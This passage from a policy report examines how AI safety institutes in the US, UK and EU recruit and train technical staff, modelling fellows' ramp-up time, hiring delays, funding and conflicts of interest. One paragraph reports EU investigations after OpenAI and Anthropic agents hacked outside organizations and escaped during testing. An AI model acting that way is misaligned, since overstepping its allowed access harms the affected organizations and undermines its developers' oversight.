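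The American case shows the effect of politics more clearly, because the center had the same budget in 2026 as in 2024 and was still testing models. In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to run classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible.

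The center still publishes some research, so AP's November report that it had stopped was too broad. NIST lists a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, done jointly with the UK institute, and an item on another Chinese model released in August. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The evaluations it lists after the June pause are of Chinese models, and Khanna noted that even these no longer cover propaganda and censorship. Staff can evidently still do the work, but how much of it the public sees and which agency acts on it depend on the White House.

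Britain has no law that would let the institute act on a bad test result, so it has to influence ministers and companies through advice. Ministers rarely publish the advice they receive, and a company may fix a problem quietly after a test. The institute's published record would therefore look much the same whether its advice was very effective or hardly effective at all.

### How technical and policy staff worked together

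The UK institute has mostly put people who knew government in charge of the organization and scientists in charge of the research. Ilott, who directed the taskforce, had been deputy head of the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Gal led the taskforce's research. Beaumont came from GCHQ and worked with Leung and with the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had been at Google DeepMind. Many of the policy and strategy staff come from the prime minister's office and national security agencies. Leung, who oversees the technical work, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, so she can explain results directly to the prime minister, who might use them.

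This arrangement spared the researchers much of the learning that slowed the academics in British departments. They did not have to work out who approves spending requests, because Ilott and his colleagues already knew. Hogarth, three months into the job, joked that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". The arrangement may also mean that many of the institute's technologists never become policy staff. That would be fine for testing but would leave the institute dependent on a few people like Leung who can do both technical and policy work.

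The U.S. AI Safety Institute began with a similar division of expertise. Kelly had worked on economic policy at the White House, Tabassi knew NIST, and Christiano knew the models. The institute also set up a taskforce that draws specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A machine-learning engineer can find out whether a model gives detailed instructions for making a pathogen, but may need a government biologist to judge whether the instructions would work. The taskforce continued after the institute was first renamed and was still growing in 2026.

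The EU has described its division of labor in more detail than the others. Under the Commission's 2026 call, technology specialists will evaluate models and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act in teams with lawyers. Operations specialists will prepare briefings, sort incoming messages from companies and follow up on missed deadlines. Paralegals will keep the case files. Legal officers need at least two or three years of relevant experience, including carrying out compliance checks or investigations. For technologists, experience of supervision or enforcement is "an asset" but not required.

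The Commission expects to teach technologists the institution-specific part of the work, or to let colleagues do it for them. The HealthCare.gov repair worked in much the same way. Because its contracts can run for six years, the Commission also has more reason to train technologists than a host office has to train a one-year fellow. But knowledge of the AI Act is valuable to every company the AI Office regulates, so a technologist who learns it well may soon be offered a better-paid job.

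These teams may already have a difficult case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Technologists can reconstruct how the agents got out and judge whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, but lawyers will have to determine whether the Office can act.

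## Staffing AI governance institutions when time is short

Governments may have only a few years to find and train technical staff to oversee AI. Some people expect AI able to do most intellectual work within that time, a view usually called "short timelines." Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that such AI could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. AI researchers as a group have expected a longer wait. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), the combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

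Neither forecast settles the date. Amodei's company sells AI, while the survey is three years old and used a stricter standard than he did. Planners can do without a date by asking which staffing plans would deliver useful people if the main decisions about powerful AI came within the next 15 to 24 months. Those people will still be available for later decisions if they stay.

### A curve for ramp-up time

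A simple formula helps to compare plans. Let *r* be a newcomer's output as a share of an experienced colleague's in the same post, after subtracting the time that others spend on helping and correcting. After *t* months in the host office,

*r(t) = 1 − (1 − r₀)e^(−t/τ)*

Here *r₀* is the starting level and *τ* (tau) is the learning time in months, so a smaller *τ* means faster learning. The starting level can be negative, because a newcomer may take up more of colleagues' time than he or she saves. The gap between the newcomer and the experienced colleague starts at *1 − r₀* and shrinks by about 63 percent every *τ* months. With *r₀* = −0.2 and *τ* = 6, the newcomer works at 56 percent of the colleague's level after six months and at 84 percent after a year.

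Adding up *r(t)* over a stay of *T* months gives the newcomer's total contribution, measured in months of an experienced colleague's work:

*T − (1 − r₀)τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))*

The first term is the work the experienced colleague would have done in the same time. The rest is the work lost while the newcomer learns. This loss never exceeds *(1 − r₀)τ*, or 7.2 months in this example, however long the newcomer stays, so a longer stay spreads it over more months.

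| Learning speed *τ* | Net contribution begins | Reaches 90% of colleague's level | Useful months in a one-year stay | Useful months in a two-year stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 0.5 | month 7.5 | 8.5 | 20.4 |
| 6 months | month 1.1 | month 14.9 | 5.8 | 16.9 |
| 12 months | month 2.2 | month 29.8 | 2.9 | 11.5 |

These values are illustrations, not estimates. Congressional fellows took two months to earn their first responsibility, but that does not determine *τ*, which describes progress on the whole job. The evidence that fellows reach full stride after about a year is vaguer but a little more informative. If full stride means 90 percent of a colleague's level, it implies a *τ* of just under five months.

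The curve probably overstates how productive newcomers are in their first weeks. It rises fastest on the first day, when many real newcomers are waiting for a laptop or a security clearance. The invented engineer in the senator's office, for example, became a net contributor only in month four. If *r₀* is −0.2, placing that moment at three and a half months requires a *τ* of about 19 months, and she would then need four years to reach 90 percent. Real learning more likely starts slowly and then speeds up. A simple correction is to count the idle weeks as part of the hiring delay instead.

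### How long hiring takes

Fellowships take a long time to place people. For its 2026 cohort, Horizon closed applications on 28 August 2025 for placements starting the following summer. According to a notice that Binghamton University reposted, applications for the next round closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, train fellows from January to March, and have them look for a host in April and May. Most fellows then start in the summer, nine to twelve months after the deadline. The full hiring time is longer because it begins when applications open.

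TechCongress is somewhat quicker. Applications for its January 2027 class closed on 25 June 2026 (TechCongress, *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*). Fellows start in early January and spend six weeks on orientation and office interviews, so they reach their host around the middle of February, seven to eight months after the deadline. Choosing the fellows takes only eight to ten weeks of that time (TechCongress, *Application & Fellowship Resources*), and the rest is mostly a wait for the common start date.

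These calendars are partly a matter of choice. TechCongress reopened applications for its January 2026 class for a limited period and reviewed them as they came in (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). Horizon has gone further with its AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) described the program on 3 July, and applications closed on 22 July. Horizon wanted people in executive-branch offices "as soon as possible", so it sought experienced candidates who could contribute from the first day and encouraged former government staff to apply. It also preferred people who already held a security clearance, since several of the likely hosts require one.

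Ordinary federal hiring looks faster than the fellowships. It took 101 days on average in fiscal year 2024, and OPM aims to cut that to 80, according to its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The average is rough because OPM lacks complete and reliable hiring data for the whole government, according to its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026). GAO's hiring data was also incomplete. *Time to Hire* (2026), by GAO's inspector general, found that hiring for the agency's most important occupations took about 103 days, and that its internal figures had left out about 30 percent of those hires.

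The 101-day figure also predates several changes that could lengthen hiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that President Trump twice extended the hiring freeze of January 2025, the second time to mid-October. An October order required each agency to set up a committee to approve every vacancy before it could be filled. The freeze exempted national security posts, an exemption that might cover someone who tests models for hacking ability but perhaps not someone who drafts testing standards.

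Hiring can take months even after candidates pass their assessments, as happened with the US Tech Force. OPM released its first two shared lists of candidates in March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider*, 2026). The housing department's technology chief would gladly have hired 50 to 100 of the candidates, but in late May the department was only just reaching background checks on the people it had chosen (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026).

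### One post and a two-year deadline

Suppose an AI governance institution decides in January 2027 to add a technical adviser, and the decisions it most needs help with will be made by January 2029, 24 months later. Filling the post through an annual fellowship round takes ten months. The fellow starts at *r₀* = −0.2, learns with *τ* = 6 and stays a year. The institution gets 5.8 useful months, and the fellow leaves two months before the deadline.

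The institution can try to halve the lead time, halve *τ*, or double the stay to two years. The table shows the useful months before the deadline for every combination.

| | *τ* = 6 | *τ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months to hire, one-year stay | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Five months to hire, one-year stay | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Ten months to hire, two-year stay | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| Five months to hire, two-year stay | 12.1 | 15.4 |

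Hiring faster adds nothing by itself here, because the fellow does the same year of work and finishes it earlier. It would help if the institution lined up a successor for the last seven months, but a second newcomer would add only about two useful months. Halving *τ* is the best single change. The best pair of changes is hiring faster and keeping the fellow longer, which more than doubles the total even though the fellow learns no faster.

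The order changes if the deadline is closer. With 15 months until the deadline and a ten-month lead time, the adviser has five months in post and contributes 0.9 useful months. Halving *τ* raises this to 2.1, while halving the lead time raises it to 4.2. A longer contract makes no difference, since the deadline arrives before even a one-year term ends.

So lead time matters most when the deadline is little more than a year away. Length of stay starts to matter once a one-year fellow would leave before the decisions come. Learning speed matters in every case. For a one-year fellow, an extra month in post adds 0.84 useful months, and cutting *τ* from six months to five adds about 0.8. But institutions have less room to improve learning speed, because they can extend a contract by twelve months or shorten a slow hiring process by five, but cannot cut a six-month *τ* by five months.

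The sum of useful months also doesn't show whether the institution has someone good at the job on the day it needs them. If a dangerous model appears in the 24th month, the one-year fellow has left, but the adviser on a two-year contract has been there for 14 months and works at 88 percent of an experienced colleague's level.

Suppose Horizon's three-month course raises *r₀* from −0.2 to zero, and the adviser stays until the deadline. An adviser who skips the course would have 17 months in post and contribute 10.2 useful months, compared with 14 months in post and 8.6 useful months for one who takes it first. On these assumptions, the course is worth having only if it does not delay the start. Fellows could look for hosts during the course because it is part-time, but Horizon matches them afterwards, partly because it thinks the training helps them win good placements.

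### Comparing the options

The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison of six ways to fill the post. Every value in the second column is a guess, chosen to be plausible.

| Option | Assumptions | Useful months by month 15 | Useful months by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year fellow | 10 months to hire, *r₀* = −0.2, *τ* = 6 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Two-year fellow | Same, but stays past the deadline | 0.9 | 7.5 |
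| Two-year fellow paired with an experienced official | *τ* = 4; the official gives 10% of his or her time for six months | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Existing official trained in AI | Two-month course, *r₀* = 0, *τ* = 12 | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| Former fellow rehired | 101 days to hire, *r₀* = 0.5, *τ* = 3 | 10.2 | 19.2 |
| Reservist called up for one year | One month to start, *r₀* = 0, *τ* = 6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

One fellow who serves two years contributes more than two successive fellows who serve a year each, for the same total salary. With *τ* = 6, the totals are 16.9 and 11.5 useful months. This assumes that equally good people will sign up for two years, but some will not leave a well-paid job for that long. Horizon offers a one-year term with an easy renewal, so fellows don't have to commit to two years at the start. Its fellows have also been able to spend one year at a think tank and the next in government.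 That may be good for a career, but the fellow has to learn a new institution halfway through.

Pairing a fellow with an experienced official adds little by month 15, because the fellow has barely arrived. By month 24 it adds about 1.2 useful months, after subtracting the official's time. The HealthCare.gov repair and the early UK AI institute both relied on this kind of division of labor, which is some evidence that it works. But the benefit may come more from sparing technologists the parts of the job that officials already know than from teaching them. A small new institution also has few experienced officials, and each can support only a few newcomers before the official's other work suffers.

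Training existing officials does surprisingly well in the table, even though the table assumes that they learn half as fast as the technologists. They are already employed and cleared, and they know how their institution works. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) describes how Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, hired for a Georgetown University think tank in 2019. Zwetsloot found technologists without policy experience "really risky" to take on, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot considered this a loss to government and started Horizon partly to correct it, and so had reason to argue the opposite.

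The table overstates the value of this option because it omits the work that the officials leave behind and assumes that they eventually match an experienced colleague. After a course, an official can probably read an evaluation report and ask a company good questions, but few will ever design an evaluation. Institutions that test models need people who can already do that when they arrive.

Former fellows come out best. By month 15, about two-thirds of their advantage over a new fellow comes from starting sooner and the rest from what they already know. The 101 days may be optimistic for anyone who needs a new clearance. The supply of former fellows is also small. Khan reports that TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. According to the program's own rough breakdown, a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry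 in more policy-oriented jobs. That leaves roughly 80 former fellows outside government, and many of them do not work on AI.

Rehiring someone who already works for another agency does not add a skilled person to government. This limits the gain from rehiring, because the 30-point effect that Linos and colleagues measured means that many of the best candidates already work in government.

No government seems to have a standing reserve for AI, made up of people with other jobs who have already passed vetting and can start within weeks. The nearest thing is the Tech Force's shared list of candidates, which OPM plans to renew every year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). But agencies still have to handle hiring, onboarding and funding, as LawAI's *US Tech Force* points out, and those steps delayed the first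 recruits. A useful reserve would finish background checks, contracts and conflict-of-interest reviews before anyone was needed, and bring its members in for a few days a year so that they knew the staff.

The reserve can respond to a deadline that nobody saw coming. Its weakness is that someone on leave from another employer will probably go back after a year, which is why the useful months in the last row stop at 6.8. It is better suited to a sudden investigation than to building an institution.

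### Whether AI assistants shorten the learning

All of these options treat learning speed as fixed, but AI assistants might change it. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support agents whose company introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live chats and was trained partly on the best agents' conversations. Agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced gained little.

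The result most relevant to ramp-up is that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Some of the improvement persisted when the software went down, so the agents had apparently learned from it. If policy staff gained as much, *τ* would fall from six months to about two, and a one-year fellow would contribute 9.6 useful months instead of the 5.8 in the table.

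The study of support agents is probably too optimistic a guide to policy work. Support agents handle thousands of similar problems, and the company can see which replies solved them, whereas an adviser handles a few dozen problems a year and nobody scores the results. Much of the best advisers' skill, such as knowing which committee aide will object, is not written down. The study also compared agents who got the tool at different times instead of assigning it at random.

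Randomized experiments on professional writing come closer to an adviser's tasks. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals tasks such as short reports and press releases, and let half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 percent less time and produced work that graders rated 18 percent better, and the weaker writers gained most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 758 management consultants. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants who had scored below average improved by 43 percent and the others by 17 percent. On a task the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

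The last result matters most for newcomers. An experienced adviser will often notice that something is wrong with a fluent but mistaken memo. A newcomer has not yet learned what to be suspicious of, and so may seem fully effective for some time before making a first serious mistake.

British trials inside government have been less conclusive. In 2024 the Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated a trial of about 1,000 licenses more closely. It found that users wrote emails and summaries faster and better than non-users, but were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in spreadsheets. It found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Neither trial followed new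 officials from their first day, so neither measured how quickly they became effective.

All of these studies used models much weaker than today's, which could do many of the same tasks with little help. The gains in drafting and research are probably larger now. Assistants can also explain anything an institution has written down, such as the rules of the House or the text of the AI Act, so newcomers should need to learn less of the job from colleagues. But *r* compares a newcomer with an experienced colleague who has the same assistant, and it rises only if newcomers gain more. The experiments suggest that they do on writing, which would leave judgment about people and politics as a larger share of the remaining gap.

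### Who should pay the fellows

Outside funding is one of the fastest ways to add staff, because a host office can accept a fellow without finding a salary in its budget. It also lets private donors decide which offices get extra help and on what subjects. Horizon has drawn most of the criticism of this arrangement. In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows paid by Horizon were working in congressional offices and agencies shaping AI rules. Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Critics argued that the foundation's network put too much weight on speculative catastrophes and too little on present harms such as discrimination, and that the licensing rules some in the network favored would protect the leading AI companies from competitors.

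The foundation had indeed incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported a month later. It had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Zwetsloot replied in the same article that the foundation had been "really hands-off", and added that Horizon takes no policy positions, passes none on to fellows, and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Horizon had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and planned to find more. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and Horizon promises in its current notice that host organizations fully supervise and direct that work.

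This is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, which nobody seems to have shown. It is a weaker answer to the worry that donors can influence policy without instructing anyone, by paying for a program that selects people who already share their concerns and introduces them to others who do. Donors also affect which subjects get attention. A senator's office that receives a free AI specialist will probably do more on AI, and if nobody funds a housing specialist, there will be none to compete for the senator's time.

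The host keeps much of the control, though. Congressional offices choose their own fellows, and an aide whose advice does not suit the member will soon lose influence. The arrangement is also more visible than the usual alternative, in which an office without its own expert relies on lobbyists. Publishing every funder and each fellow's placement and portfolio would let outsiders check whether one donor's fellows cluster around particular bills. Having several donors with different views would also help.

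Zwetsloot does not see fellowships as a lasting solution, because they are too small and government needs the expertise permanently in-house. In 2023 Zwetsloot also warned against paying so much that a program attracts people who would not later accept a government salary. Horizon's standard base salary was then $105,000. The Rapid Response fellowship pays $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In the formula's terms, Horizon is getting a higher starting level and a shorter lead time, but probably a shorter stay. Although this would be a poor way to staff an agency for ten years, it is a sensible trade with a deadline 15 months away.

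### Recruits from AI companies

Public funding does not remove conflicts of interest, because many people with the right skills come from the companies that the institutions oversee. The Tech Force pays its recruits from agency budgets, but it also borrows managers who are on unpaid leave from industry. The Justice Department's legal office has approved letting these managers keep company stock that they have earned but not yet received. They gain if their company's share price rises, and they expect to return there. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that more than 15 such managers were in the pipeline and that the first, whose employer was not public, would work at OPM.

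Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver. This protects the public but limits the work a recruit can do. If a former employer accounts for 30 percent of an institution's cases and no other work fills the gap, a one-year adviser's 5.8 useful months fall to about four. The problem is worse in AI than in most fields because a handful of companies build the strongest models, so staying out of one company's cases can mean missing the most important ones.

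TechCongress asks its fellows to sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. The definition covers past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, and a partner's financial interests. Fellows must also follow House and Senate ethics rules and may have to disclose their finances. These rules deal better with financial interests than with loyalty to a former employer, because an engineer who has sold every share may still agree with former colleagues about which risks are serious, or may hope to be hired back.

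Asked about the revolving door, Zwetsloot said that people who have worked at a big AI company do not necessarily support it, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and these critics know where a company's safety claims are weakest. An institution that refused to hire former company staff would lose much of the small pool of people who have worked on frontier models. An institution that hires them can reduce the risk of bias by requiring them to sell their shares before they start, assigning them to other companies' cases at first, and having someone without industry ties review their conclusions.

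A ban on returning to industry soon after leaving government would reduce conflicts of interest among departing officials, but about a third of TechCongress fellows go back to industry, and some would not have come if they had to give up that option. The ban would most deter the people who can start soonest and need the least teaching. A narrower rule, which barred former officials from dealing with their old institution on a company's behalf for a year or two, would prevent many of these conflicts while leaving them free to take technical jobs.
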